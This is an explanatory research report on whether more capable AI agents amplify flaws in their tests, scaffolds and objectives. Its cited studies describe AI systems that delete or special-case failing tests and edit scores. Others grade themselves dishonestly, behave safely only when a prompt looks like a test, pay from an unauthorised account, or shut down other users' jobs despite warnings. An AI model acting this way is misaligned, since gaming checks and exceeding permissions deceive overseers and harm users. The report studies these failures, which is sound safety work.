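# Whether More Capable AI Agents Amplify Flaws in the Systems They Operate Within

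## The claim and how it can be tested

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeating a loop in which it plans a step, calls a tool and reads the result. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use this loop to distinguish an agent from a model that only answers a prompt. The model only produces text, so it cannot run the loop alone. It needs a scaffold, which is the surrounding software and text that supply its instructions, tools, memory and working loop. Many writers call all or part of the scaffold a "harness". Outside the scaffold, the system consists of the tests used to judge the agent's output, the permissions it holds, and any other agents or people it deals with.

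A flaw is a feature of any part of the system that leads away from what its designers or users want when the agent goes along with it or exploits it. The dispute is about how the damage changes when a more capable model replaces a weaker one and the flaw remains. Amplification means that the damage grows with capability, while compensation means that it shrinks because the agent notices the flaw and handles it well. Capability is how well a model performs demanding tasks in a system without such flaws. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they use model size, model tier, release date or the amount of reasoning as a proxy.

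Some flaws arise only when parts of a system interact. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, read 3,037 well-discussed issue reports from four agent projects and found 255 bugs that appear only when scaffold code mishandles a particular response from the model. In one of them, the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, copied a parent agent's history into a sub-agent, which treated that history as its own instructions and began to spawn further sub-agents. The most common symptom, in 108 of the 255 bugs, was a silent error, in which the agent's reply reads well and no warning appears, but the result is wrong.

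### A wrong test

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to make a failing test pass. The code being tested correctly determines whether a year is a leap year, but the test wrongly expects 2100 to be one. In the Gregorian calendar, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The agent can read the test, edit any file in the project and run the tests again.

Wrong tests are common, even in collections that experts have cleaned. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems drawn from real repairs to open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of them, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138. The rate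 is probably lower for the whole set, since the audit covered only problems that o3 struggled with, but even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

The guidance that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models covers nearly this case. If a user asks for edits so that the tests don't fail, and Claude can't find a good general solution, it should tell the user rather than write code that special-cases the tests. In the leap-year example, the agent should therefore leave the function alone and report that the test's expected value for 2100 is wrong.

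The agent can go wrong by assuming the flawed test is correct and rewriting the rule so that every fourth year is a leap year. A weak agent might stop there or botch the edit. A capable one might notice that the billing code and the date picker now disagree with the new rule, change them to match, and update the documentation, so that the whole project consistently uses the wrong calendar.

The agent can also go wrong by exploiting the flaw. It leaves the rule unchanged and adds a line that returns "true" whenever the input is 2100, or it deletes the test. Either way, the test run shows no failures. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring or the environment instead of doing the intended task. It is one form of optimising a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the true objective.

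Greater capability should affect obeying a wrong test and exploiting a weak one differently. An agent can obey a wrong test without suspecting that it is wrong, so better recognition of errors should reduce the damage. To exploit a weak test, an agent generally has to find the weakness, and better recognition of errors makes that easier. Real cases can blur the distinction. In *that time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026), a developer describes what happened after standing instructions made an agent responsible for every test and likened a single failure to the failure of the project. The agent set about deleting the tests. When the developer asked five sessions of the model why, four gave much the same answer, that tests which do not exist cannot fail. The developer had lost the logs and was paraphrasing, and a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence anyway. Still, the case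 combines a badly worded instruction with a weakness the agent exploited, since nobody had thought to withhold permission to delete the tests.

### The two positions

The general argument for amplification comes from work on misalignment, meaning model behaviour that goes against what its developers want. In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, a 2025 post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt gives several reasons why the risk should rise. Models that can do more reasoning out of human sight are more likely to become badly misaligned without anyone detecting it. People use capable models more, for higher stakes, with wider permissions and less checking. Capable models are also better at carrying out a harmful course of action if they start one. Greenblatt guesses that, with basically no mitigation, AIs that triple the pace of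 AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to around 5% for AIs that speed up the research tenfold, and to 25% for AIs just able to automate it entirely. Greenblatt calls all of these guesses very uncertain.

Only part of this argument about faults in the model applies to faults in the system. The leap-year agent has no hidden goals, but the points about reach and skill still apply. A firm that trusts its coding agent gives it more reach by letting it merge its own changes, and an agent skilled enough to complete a task will also complete the wrong one.

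Anthropic illustrated the claim with an analogy in its April 2026 system card (the document that accompanies a model and describes its testing) for Claude Mythos Preview. A seasoned mountain guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to more dangerous places. The company described the model as its best-aligned to date on essentially every dimension it could measure, but also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk. In one incident, a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end a single evaluation job, and it took down all users' similar jobs despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the less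 capable Claude Sonnet 5 reached a similar conclusion compared with earlier Sonnet models.

Compensation rests on the more familiar expectation that a better worker depends less on their surroundings. An agent that knows the calendar does not need a correct test to get leap years right. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), published five days before the risk update, argues that scaffolds encode assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. For example, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended its work too early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold, so the engineers added resets that cleared the context. Claude Opus 4.5 did not stop early, so the resets were no longer needed. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) supports the same view, since scaffolding helps most where the model makes errors that it can correct, and a stronger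 model makes fewer.

The expectation is common enough that Starace (2026) registered it as a hypothesis in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before collecting data, but the results went against it. The same happened to a similar prediction in *It's Not the Capability* (2026). The reasoning also has a gap, because a model that no longer needs the help of context resets would not necessarily disregard a wrong instruction. A model that follows instructions more reliably might well be more likely to follow it.

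### An accounting of the damage

A simple formula helps to show where the two positions part. It is this reference's own device, and none of the works cited uses it:

**expected damage = (1 − n × a) × t × s**

Here n is the chance that the agent notices the flaw, a is the chance that it acts well once it has noticed, t is the share of the flawed course of action that it carries out, and s is the harm if it carries out all of it. The term in brackets is the chance that the agent goes ahead. Anthropic's risk assessment makes a related distinction between whether a model attempts a harmful action and whether the attempt succeeds.

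Set s to 1 and compare three agents. All the values are invented.

| Agent | n | a | t | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Strong, notices but complies | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Strong, heeds what it notices | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

The weak agent almost never sees that the test is wrong, but it gets only a fifth of the way into rewriting the calendar. The strong agent that complies usually sees the error and carries on regardless. The strong agent in the last row notices four flaws in five and handles nine in ten of those properly, yet it still does more damage than the weak one because its t is 4.5 times as high. To do only as much damage as the weak agent, its chance of going ahead would have to be lower by the same factor, about 0.21 instead of 0.95. With n at 0.8, that requires an a of nearly 0.99.

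Other values reverse the order. Raising both n and a to 0.95 reduces the strong agent's damage to 0.09. If the heedful agent stays the same but the weak one gets halfway, the weak one does more damage, 0.48 against 0.25. The formula therefore cannot settle the dispute, but it does show that an agent that is better at noticing flaws does not necessarily compensate for them, and that a more thorough agent does not necessarily amplify them.

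This formula fits an obeyed flaw best. An agent that never spots a loophole cannot deliberately use it, so for an exploited flaw the chance of going ahead is closer to n × (1 − a). With the same invented values, that chance is 0.01 for the weak agent, 0.54 for the strong agent that gives in to temptation and 0.07 for the strong agent that mostly resists. Under this second formula, noticing a loophole is itself a source of danger when a is low.

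This report keeps n and a separate instead of merging them into a single chance of handling the flaw, because agents can notice a flaw and still act badly. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models work that had been verified as correct, then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The workspace still held evidence supporting the work, but the models couldn't access the facts that would have settled the matter, so the right response was to keep the work and ask. In one task, an infrastructure lead blamed an approved security certificate binding for a fault. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that no replacement existed and that removing the binding would disable encrypted connections, but deleted it anyway.

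Claude Sonnet 5 made full use of the evidence in 93% of runs and damaged the work in 8% of those. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model, made full use of it in only 25%. Among the runs in which Claude Opus 5 did damage, 59% came after it had recovered and cited the evidence, whereas 95% of the small model's damaging runs followed an acceptance of blame. Mao and colleagues conclude that capability moves the failure from what an agent says to what it does. That is a fair description of how the failures differ, but Opus 5 damaged the work in about 20% of all runs and the small model in 60%, so the totals favour compensation. Damage does not fall consistently with capability, however, since GPT-5.6-Sol, a frontier release of July 2026, did damage in 48% of runs.

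### Why a trend across releases misleads

The obvious test is to compare the damage done by successive models, but the results are hard to interpret because developers change at least two things between releases. The new model is more capable, and it has also had different alignment training, the part of training meant to make it behave as its developers intend. If the damage falls, the only reason may be that alignment training improved.

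*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that placed models partway through a misaligned course of action and recorded whether they continued it. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined to continue in about 91% of cases, and the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet in about 76%. Release date predicted the results better than size did, which the paper explains by suggesting that Haiku, the newer of the two, probably had more recent safety training. The same results would therefore show amplification if the two models were ranked by size, but compensation if they were ranked by release date.

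The confounding can occur within a single model's development. All the severe incidents that Anthropic described for Mythos Preview involved earlier versions, which predated some of its most effective training interventions. The company adjusted the training several times to address these behaviours and judged the final version greatly improved. A study of an early version and a study of the final version could therefore report quite different behaviour under the same model name.

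Training can also improve a test score without improving much else. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes training a model on ethical dilemmas that resembled one of its own evaluations. Misalignment fell on that evaluation but not on separate auditing measures. If scores rose on a well-known test of flawed systems, the improvement might likewise be limited to that test.

A loss of capability can also be mistaken for bad conduct. If graders count an answer as deceptive or sycophantic whenever it departs from a reference answer, a model that has only become worse at the task will look less aligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) addresses this by pairing each model trained on data meant to induce misalignment with a control that has the same configuration and random seed and differs only in the text of the training answers. At comparable changes in capability, bad behaviour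 rose by 0.261 on average in the first group and fell by 0.023 in the controls, so the content of the training was responsible. Testing whether more capable agents amplify flaws in their systems requires models with the same alignment training but different capability. Producing such models deliberately requires control of the whole training process, which few researchers outside the developers have.

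### The available designs

Comparing tiers within one model family is the nearest common substitute. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) does this for agents under pressure to hit a performance target, and assumes that training is constant within a family. In OpenAI's gpt-oss family, the smaller model was safe and the larger one unsafe in 12.5% of cases. In Qwen3.6, the larger model was safe and the smaller one unsafe in 16.2% of cases, and the reverse was true in 1.2%. These opposite results suggest that size alone does not determine which model is safer. The assumption of constant training is also doubtful, as the Haiku and Sonnet result shows. Starace compared three Claude tiers, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so version number rose along with tier.

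Running one model on the same task at different levels of reasoning effort avoids this problem, because the weights, and therefore the alignment training, stay the same. However, it tests only a narrow notion of capability. Extra reasoning may help the agent work out that 2100 is not a leap year, but it doesn't add knowledge or skills that the model lacked. It may also give the agent more opportunity to talk itself into a shortcut. Starace planned to run the models with reasoning on but switched it off for all of them because the costs were unpredictable, so that comparison provides no evidence about the effect of reasoning effort.

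Running one model with and without the flaw measures how much the flaw lowers its results, which the other designs can miss. The loss is the agent's result in a sound system minus its result in the flawed one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a weak agent completes 40 tasks out of 100 in a sound system and 35 in a flawed one, while a strong agent completes 90 and 70. The strong agent loses 20 tasks to the flaw and the weak agent loses 5, but a ranking of final scores would make the strong agent appear to cope better because it is far ahead in both systems. Part of the difference in losses arises because the strong agent had more to lose, so the proportional losses are worth reporting too. They are 22% for the strong agent and 12.5% for the weak one.

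The false-accusation experiment comes close to this design, because every scored run starts from a state in which no downstream check fails, so any later failure is a loss from a known baseline. Mao and colleagues also moved some models between scaffolds. Grok-4.5 damaged the work in 27% of runs under Claude Code and in 43% under another scaffold, OpenCode, although it failed to use the evidence about as often in both. In the formula, n stayed roughly the same and a fell, even though the model didn't change.

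Comparing a single model with and without the flaw doesn't show whether capability matters. The experimenter has to repeat the comparison across model tiers or levels of effort and see whether the harm from the flaw grows. A fair laboratory comparison also gives every model the same permissions, so it leaves out the part of Greenblatt's argument about reach, which is that people outside the laboratory give stronger agents access to more things they could break. Mythos Preview is a difficult case for such experiments because Anthropic judged its overall risk to be higher, even though it found all the versions it had used to be less risky than Claude Opus 4.6 on every assessment that isolated the model's own propensities. Anthropic attributed the higher risk to what the new model could do and to the uses people would now find for it.

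## Optimising a flawed objective

The leap-year test is wrong about one kind of input, but the flaws in most objectives that people give to AI systems are less clearly bounded. These objectives match what people want over the range of behaviour the designers had in mind, and diverge from it somewhere beyond that range. Research on this kind of flaw is older than language-model agents and provides the most developed theory of amplification. Much of it concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out behaviour and training strengthens whatever earns more reward.

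### Why the true result rises and then falls

Suppose a developer trains a model to write helpful answers but scores them with a measure that gives credit for length. The first answers are too terse, so as the model learns to write more, both the score and the answers improve. Once the answers contain everything a reader needs, extra length still raises the score but doesn't help the reader, and eventually the padding makes the answers worse. The model does whatever raises the score throughout, but it eventually runs out of changes that also improve the answers.

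Random noise in the score is not enough to make the true value fall as the score rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a proxy equal to the true value plus independent random noise. Choosing the answer with the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for luck. If the true value and the noise are both normally distributed, the real share of any gain in the score is, on average, the variance of the true value divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, half of each gain is real. The true value therefore keeps rising, though it falls further behind the score. It goes down only if the proxy stops tracking it in unfamiliar cases, as length does, or if raising the proxy uses up something valuable that the proxy leaves out.

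In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse how bad it can be to omit things a person values from an agent's objective. They describe the world by L attributes, all of which the person values. The person's utility U and a constraint function C are both continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. Only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so having more of one attribute eventually means having less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent receives a proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in J < L of the attributes and ignores the rest. It then keeps changing the world so that the proxy approaches the highest value the constraint allows, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.

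They first prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute in that state is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly, use what that frees to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

That need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable, but their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Suppose that for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, which here means roughly that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Then for any u, however low, any proxy of the kind described, and any attribute it omits, optimisation brings utility down to u or lower if the attribute's floor is low enough. Without compactness, this guarantee fails for some proxy.

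Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, and the proxy includes only the first two. In an example with invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute, revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8, giving a utility of 17.6. As the agent shifts resources towards the first two, utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. The proxy is then 10 and can still rise, so the agent continues until the first two reach about 7.1 and the others fall to zero. Utility and the proxy are then both 14.1, which leaves utility lower than at the start.

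This model has no variable for capability. Its agent always reaches the end of the path, whereas a weaker one might stop near the top of the hill because it can't find further improvements. The theorem therefore supports the claim that capability amplifies flaws only where more capable agents get further along the path. It also requires a fixed proxy and an agent that never stops, so it has little bearing on a coding agent that finishes once the tests pass.

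Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that one remedy is for people to keep replacing the proxy with one built on whatever they currently value most at the margin. An agent that wastes nothing will then make steady improvements, provided that it does not change the world too much between revisions. This remedy depends on speed, because a faster agent leaves people less time to revise.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, establish conditions under which pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes provably ends in catastrophe once an agent is capable enough. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. Limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes, so an agent of intermediate capability does best. They hold that this applies to any objective that current industrial methods produce.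 Even if they are right about the objectives, it is an empirical question whether a trained agent pursues its objective so single-mindedly.

### Measuring the turn

Because developers cannot score every answer of a language model by hand, they collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and optimise the language model against the predictions. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement. Gao and colleagues wanted to track the true reward during optimisation, but human labels are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They could then measure the gold score at any point while optimising against a proxy.

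They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its starting behaviour. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The distance d is its square root:

**d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)**

Here π₀ is the model's distribution over answers at the start and π is its distribution after optimisation.

The simplest method they studied is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With the gold reward defined as zero at the start, it followed this curve:

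**R(d) = d(α − βd)**

The coefficient α is the initial rate of gain, and β determines how quickly the gain erodes. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the curve is as follows.

| Distance d | Gold reward R |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

The gold reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. At d = 10 the model is no better than when it started, and beyond that it is worse. These coefficients are only for illustration. In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each prompt. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. They had settled on the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, so the run to 60,000 tested its predictions.

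For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was R(d) = d(α − β log d). It also rises and then falls, but its decline is proportionally longer, with the peak at about 37% of the distance at which the reward returns to zero, compared with 50% for best-of-n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall, fitted by the same formula, in training methods that use no separate reward model. The paper uses GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the true reward.

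A better proxy postpones the decline. Gao and colleagues found that β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, and that training it on more comparisons also helped. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion.

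Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks a loss. Because this limit grows only logarithmically, collecting more data is a poor way to keep up with stronger optimisation. Leaving constants aside, making good use of twice the divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons. The largest dataset Aouad and colleagues used had 300,000 comparisons, and squaring that gives 90 billion.

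The horizontal axis so far has been the amount of optimisation, not the capability of the model. To test whether the two go together, Gao and colleagues optimised models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model did not overoptimise faster, although the researchers had thought it might. It started with a higher gold score and gained less. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores, which indicates how far a model has exploited the proxy, was also almost the same. The larger model also moved a shorter distance in the same number of training steps.

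This counts against the simplest version of the amplification claim, in which size alone makes a model exploit a flawed proxy more. But the comparison covers only two model sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy. Gao and colleagues cautioned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### Sudden drops in small agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, got a different answer by varying the agent more widely. They used four simulated environments, in which the agent drives some of the cars on a road network, tightens or relaxes social distancing during a COVID-19 outbreak, flies a plane over a river in the Atari game Riverraid, or gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. They wrote nine flawed proxies for these environments, trained agents on each proxy alone, and scored them on the true reward.

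| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | – |
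| COVID-19 | No account of political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Medical risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As networks grew, the proxy reward tended to rise, and in five of the nine cases the true reward fell. Three further measures served as checks. In Riverraid, longer training against a proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The table shows no fall for that flaw, presumably because it is based mainly on network size. In the traffic environment, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing for infection, which gave the COVID-19 agent a better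 view of the outbreak, lowered the true reward slightly.

In the traffic case where the proxy was average speed, the true reward dropped suddenly as agents got larger. The agent controls a car that has to join a highway from a ramp. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Above a certain size, agents learned to stop the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then never had to brake, so average speed rose, but the stopped car went nowhere and average commuting time got worse. Pan and colleagues call such a shift a phase transition. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no reason to expect it. Checking whether the proxy correlates with the true reward might have given a warning, because the correlation was negative, but Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation only in this case. In others, agents exploited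 the proxy even though the correlation was positive.

Five cases out of nine is not a base rate, since the researchers designed the proxies to be flawed. In two of the five, the loss comes entirely from something the proxy omitted by design. The larger COVID-19 agent imposed restrictions early and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It counts as worse because the true reward includes the political damage of restricting people before they can see why. The larger insulin agent reduced the patient's medical risk, but the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Both cases are amplification under the definition used here, although some patients might well prefer the larger insulin agent.

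The Riverraid agent that lost reward for shooting shows the opposite. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points in the real game. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. Otherwise, the proxy and true rewards rose together across the full range of skill the agents could reach, so the flaw did no harm.

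None of these agents could have compensated for a flaw in its objective. An agent trained only on average speed has no information about what commuters want, so it cannot detect that the objective is wrong. A language model, trained on a great deal of text about commuters, could in principle recognise that leaving a commuter on a ramp is bad traffic policy.

### Language models that know better

*Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026), a doctoral dissertation by the 2022 study's first author, examines language-model agents whose weights do not change. Optimisation happens during use, as an agent acts, sees the result in its context, and tries again. Pan calls the outcome in-context reward hacking if both the proxy and some harmful side effect are higher at the end of the sequence than at the start.

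In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 news topics and tried to make each version more engaging than the last, with GPT-3.5 judging which was better. Engagement and toxicity both rose over successive rounds. A request to avoid toxicity weakened the effect but did not remove it. In another experiment, agents worked on simulated tasks with tools that sometimes returned errors. Working around the errors let them complete more tasks, but their violations of the user's unstated constraints became more serious as they met more errors. One agent had to make a payment from an account with too little money. It looked up the user's other accounts and paid from one of those without asking.

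Pan repeated the tweet experiment with three sizes of Claude 3, and both engagement and toxicity rose with size. Pan's explanation is that larger models follow instructions better and are therefore more likely to exploit an underspecified one. Amplification predicts this effect, and it appeared in models that could surely recognise a toxic tweet. The evidence is slight, however, because the toxicity scores stayed at or below about 0.1 on a scale that runs to 1, a model rated the engagement, and the three models may differ in alignment training as well as size. The dissertation is from May 2026, but the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024.

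The payment is the more instructive case because the unauthorised transfer came from a skill people want in a capable agent, the ability to find a way round an error.

A team led by Pin-Yu Chen at IBM Research, with colleagues at the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab, returned to flaws in training. They presented their results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four "vulnerability games", each a training environment with a planted loophole:

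- Test prompts and ordinary prompts differed in writing style, and models learned to behave safely only when the style suggested a test.
- Models graded their own answers under occasional audits. When audits were rare, the models learned to report every answer as correct.
- The reward for a summary depended on overlapping word sequences, and models produced summaries that scored well but were less coherent and useful.
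- Models submitted code in a data file that also contained a score, and learned to change the score instead of solving the task.

Nobody instructed the models to cheat. In the first two games, they found the exploit by chance and received a reward for it, and training then reinforced it. In the summary game, cheating earned rewards from the beginning. According to IBM Research, exploits became more frequent as capability increased, often alongside real improvement at the task, so a developer watching the task score would have seen progress.

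That trend fits amplification, but IBM Research reports it without rates, and the experiment's design could also explain it. Training that rewards both the task and the exploit will increase both, even if better models have no special tendency to cheat. This explanation accounts less easily for the results on transfer. Models that had learned one exploit generally did better at others or found them sooner, and a "student" model trained on a cheating "teacher" cheated more. A flaw in one training environment can therefore affect how an agent behaves in systems that never contained the flaw. How often current models exploit tests in real work is a separate question.

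*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, most of them newly documented and told first-hand. It argues that foundation models, the large models trained on internet-scale data, have not solved the problem of exploited objectives and can "supercharge" it. The collection can't establish how often such surprises occur, because people don't submit accounts of systems that behaved as expected. It does show why developers are reluctant to limit optimisation, since the search that finds loopholes also finds good solutions that people don't expect. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a move in the second game so unconventional that some observers suspected an operator's error, and it went on to win.

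### Incoherent failure

Everything above assumes that a capable agent pursues its objective, right or wrong, with some consistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested that assumption by splitting models' errors into two parts:

**error = bias² + variance**

Bias is the error in a model's average behaviour over many attempts at the same task, and variance is the scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a mean squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same mean squared error, but all of it comes from variance because the average answer is correct. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. An agent that reliably pursued a wrong goal would score near 0, and one that failed in a different way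 each time would score near 1.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, SWE-bench programming problems and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Incoherence grew with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Because longer reasoning usually goes with harder tasks, they also compared attempts at the same task. Attempts that ran longer than the median were markedly more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Setting a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence in most models, but only slightly compared with the difference between longer and shorter attempts.

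Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made fewer errors overall. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

The researchers then set up a case in which the objective was known exactly. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster, which means they learned the objective sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

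These findings weaken one part of the case for amplification. An agent has to stay consistent over a long series of actions to follow a wrong rule through forty files, and Hägele and colleagues found that agents are least consistent over long series. The share of a flawed course that a capable agent carries out, which is a term in the formula for expected damage, may therefore be smaller on long tasks than its skill on short ones would suggest. The findings have less bearing on flaws that an agent can exploit in one step, such as a score it can edit or a test it can delete. Incoherence can also cause harm. Hägele and colleagues compare such failures to industrial accidents, and an agent with wide permissions can cause one by acting unpredictably, even if it isn't pursuing any goal.

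The study hardly tested flawed objectives, so it is not evidence that capable agents do not follow them. Hägele and colleagues believed that their tasks contained no meaningful misspecification. SWE-bench may be an exception, since OpenAI's audit found many faulty tests in a subset that experts had already cleaned, and a correct repair that a faulty test always rejected would count as bias. But Hägele and colleagues did not set out to plant flaws. Bias has two components: how far the model's average behaviour departs from its training objective, and how far that objective departs from what its designers intended. If the objective were flawed, they would expect greater capability to shrink the first component, along with the variance, but not to change the second, which they worry would come to dominate.

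The two components can also cancel, so a more capable agent can do worse in absolute terms. In the best-of-n example, the true reward peaks at d = 5. Suppose the training objective favours d = 10. A weak agent that falls 5 short of that target reaches the peak by accident and earns 2.5, because its error offsets the flaw in the objective. A stronger agent reaches 10 and earns nothing. It has less bias relative to its training objective but more relative to what the designers wanted.

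Hägele and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking and badly specified goals, and less about a perfect optimiser with a goal that nobody trained into it. They did the research in the summer of 2025, so the balance between bias and variance may differ in newer models. Variance also does not always protect against a flawed objective. In IBM's self-grading game, models first found the dishonest answer by chance, and training then made it their usual answer.

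## Exploiting faulty tests and scoring

To exploit a faulty test, an agent must be able to find the weakness and make the exploit work, and it must be willing to do so. In the formula for exploited flaws, finding the weakness is n, willingness to use it is 1 − a, and making the exploit work is part of t. Greater capability should raise n and t almost by definition, but its effect on a is much less clear. Developers also try to raise a directly through alignment training.

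A published cheating rate combines all of these, and evaluators combine them differently. Suppose two agents each try an exploit in 60% of runs, and the weaker one succeeds in 40% of its attempts and the stronger one in 90%. An evaluator who counts successes will report rates of 24% and 54%, and may conclude that the stronger agent is more than twice as dishonest, while one who counts attempts will report 60% for both.

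### Tests that no honest solution can pass

It is usually impossible to tell from a passing test whether the agent cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) addressed this with *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark on which an honest agent should score zero. They took problems from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong value, like the leap-year test that expects 2100 to be a leap year. In the "conflicting" version, the original test stays beside a copy that expects a different result, so no ordinary function can satisfy both.

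For the SWE-bench problems, the researchers ran the altered tests against the known correct repair and against unrepaired code, and dropped any problem where either passed. That left 349 SWE-bench problems. They also used 103 problems from LiveCodeBench, and every problem had both versions. On the SWE-bench problems, agents could read and edit the tests. They could submit up to ten times, and after each failure they learned which tests had failed. The researchers instructed them to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. An agent can pass only by breaking these instructions, so the researchers use the pass rate as the cheating rate.

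The inference is a little weaker for the one-off version. OpenAI's audit found that some SWE-bench descriptions leave out details that the tests require, so an agent might reasonably take a missing detail from an altered test, but this excuse doesn't apply to the conflicting version.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench problems, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 48%. On the conflicting ones, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles, probably in part because the agents there had no tools and could not edit the test file. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are historical.

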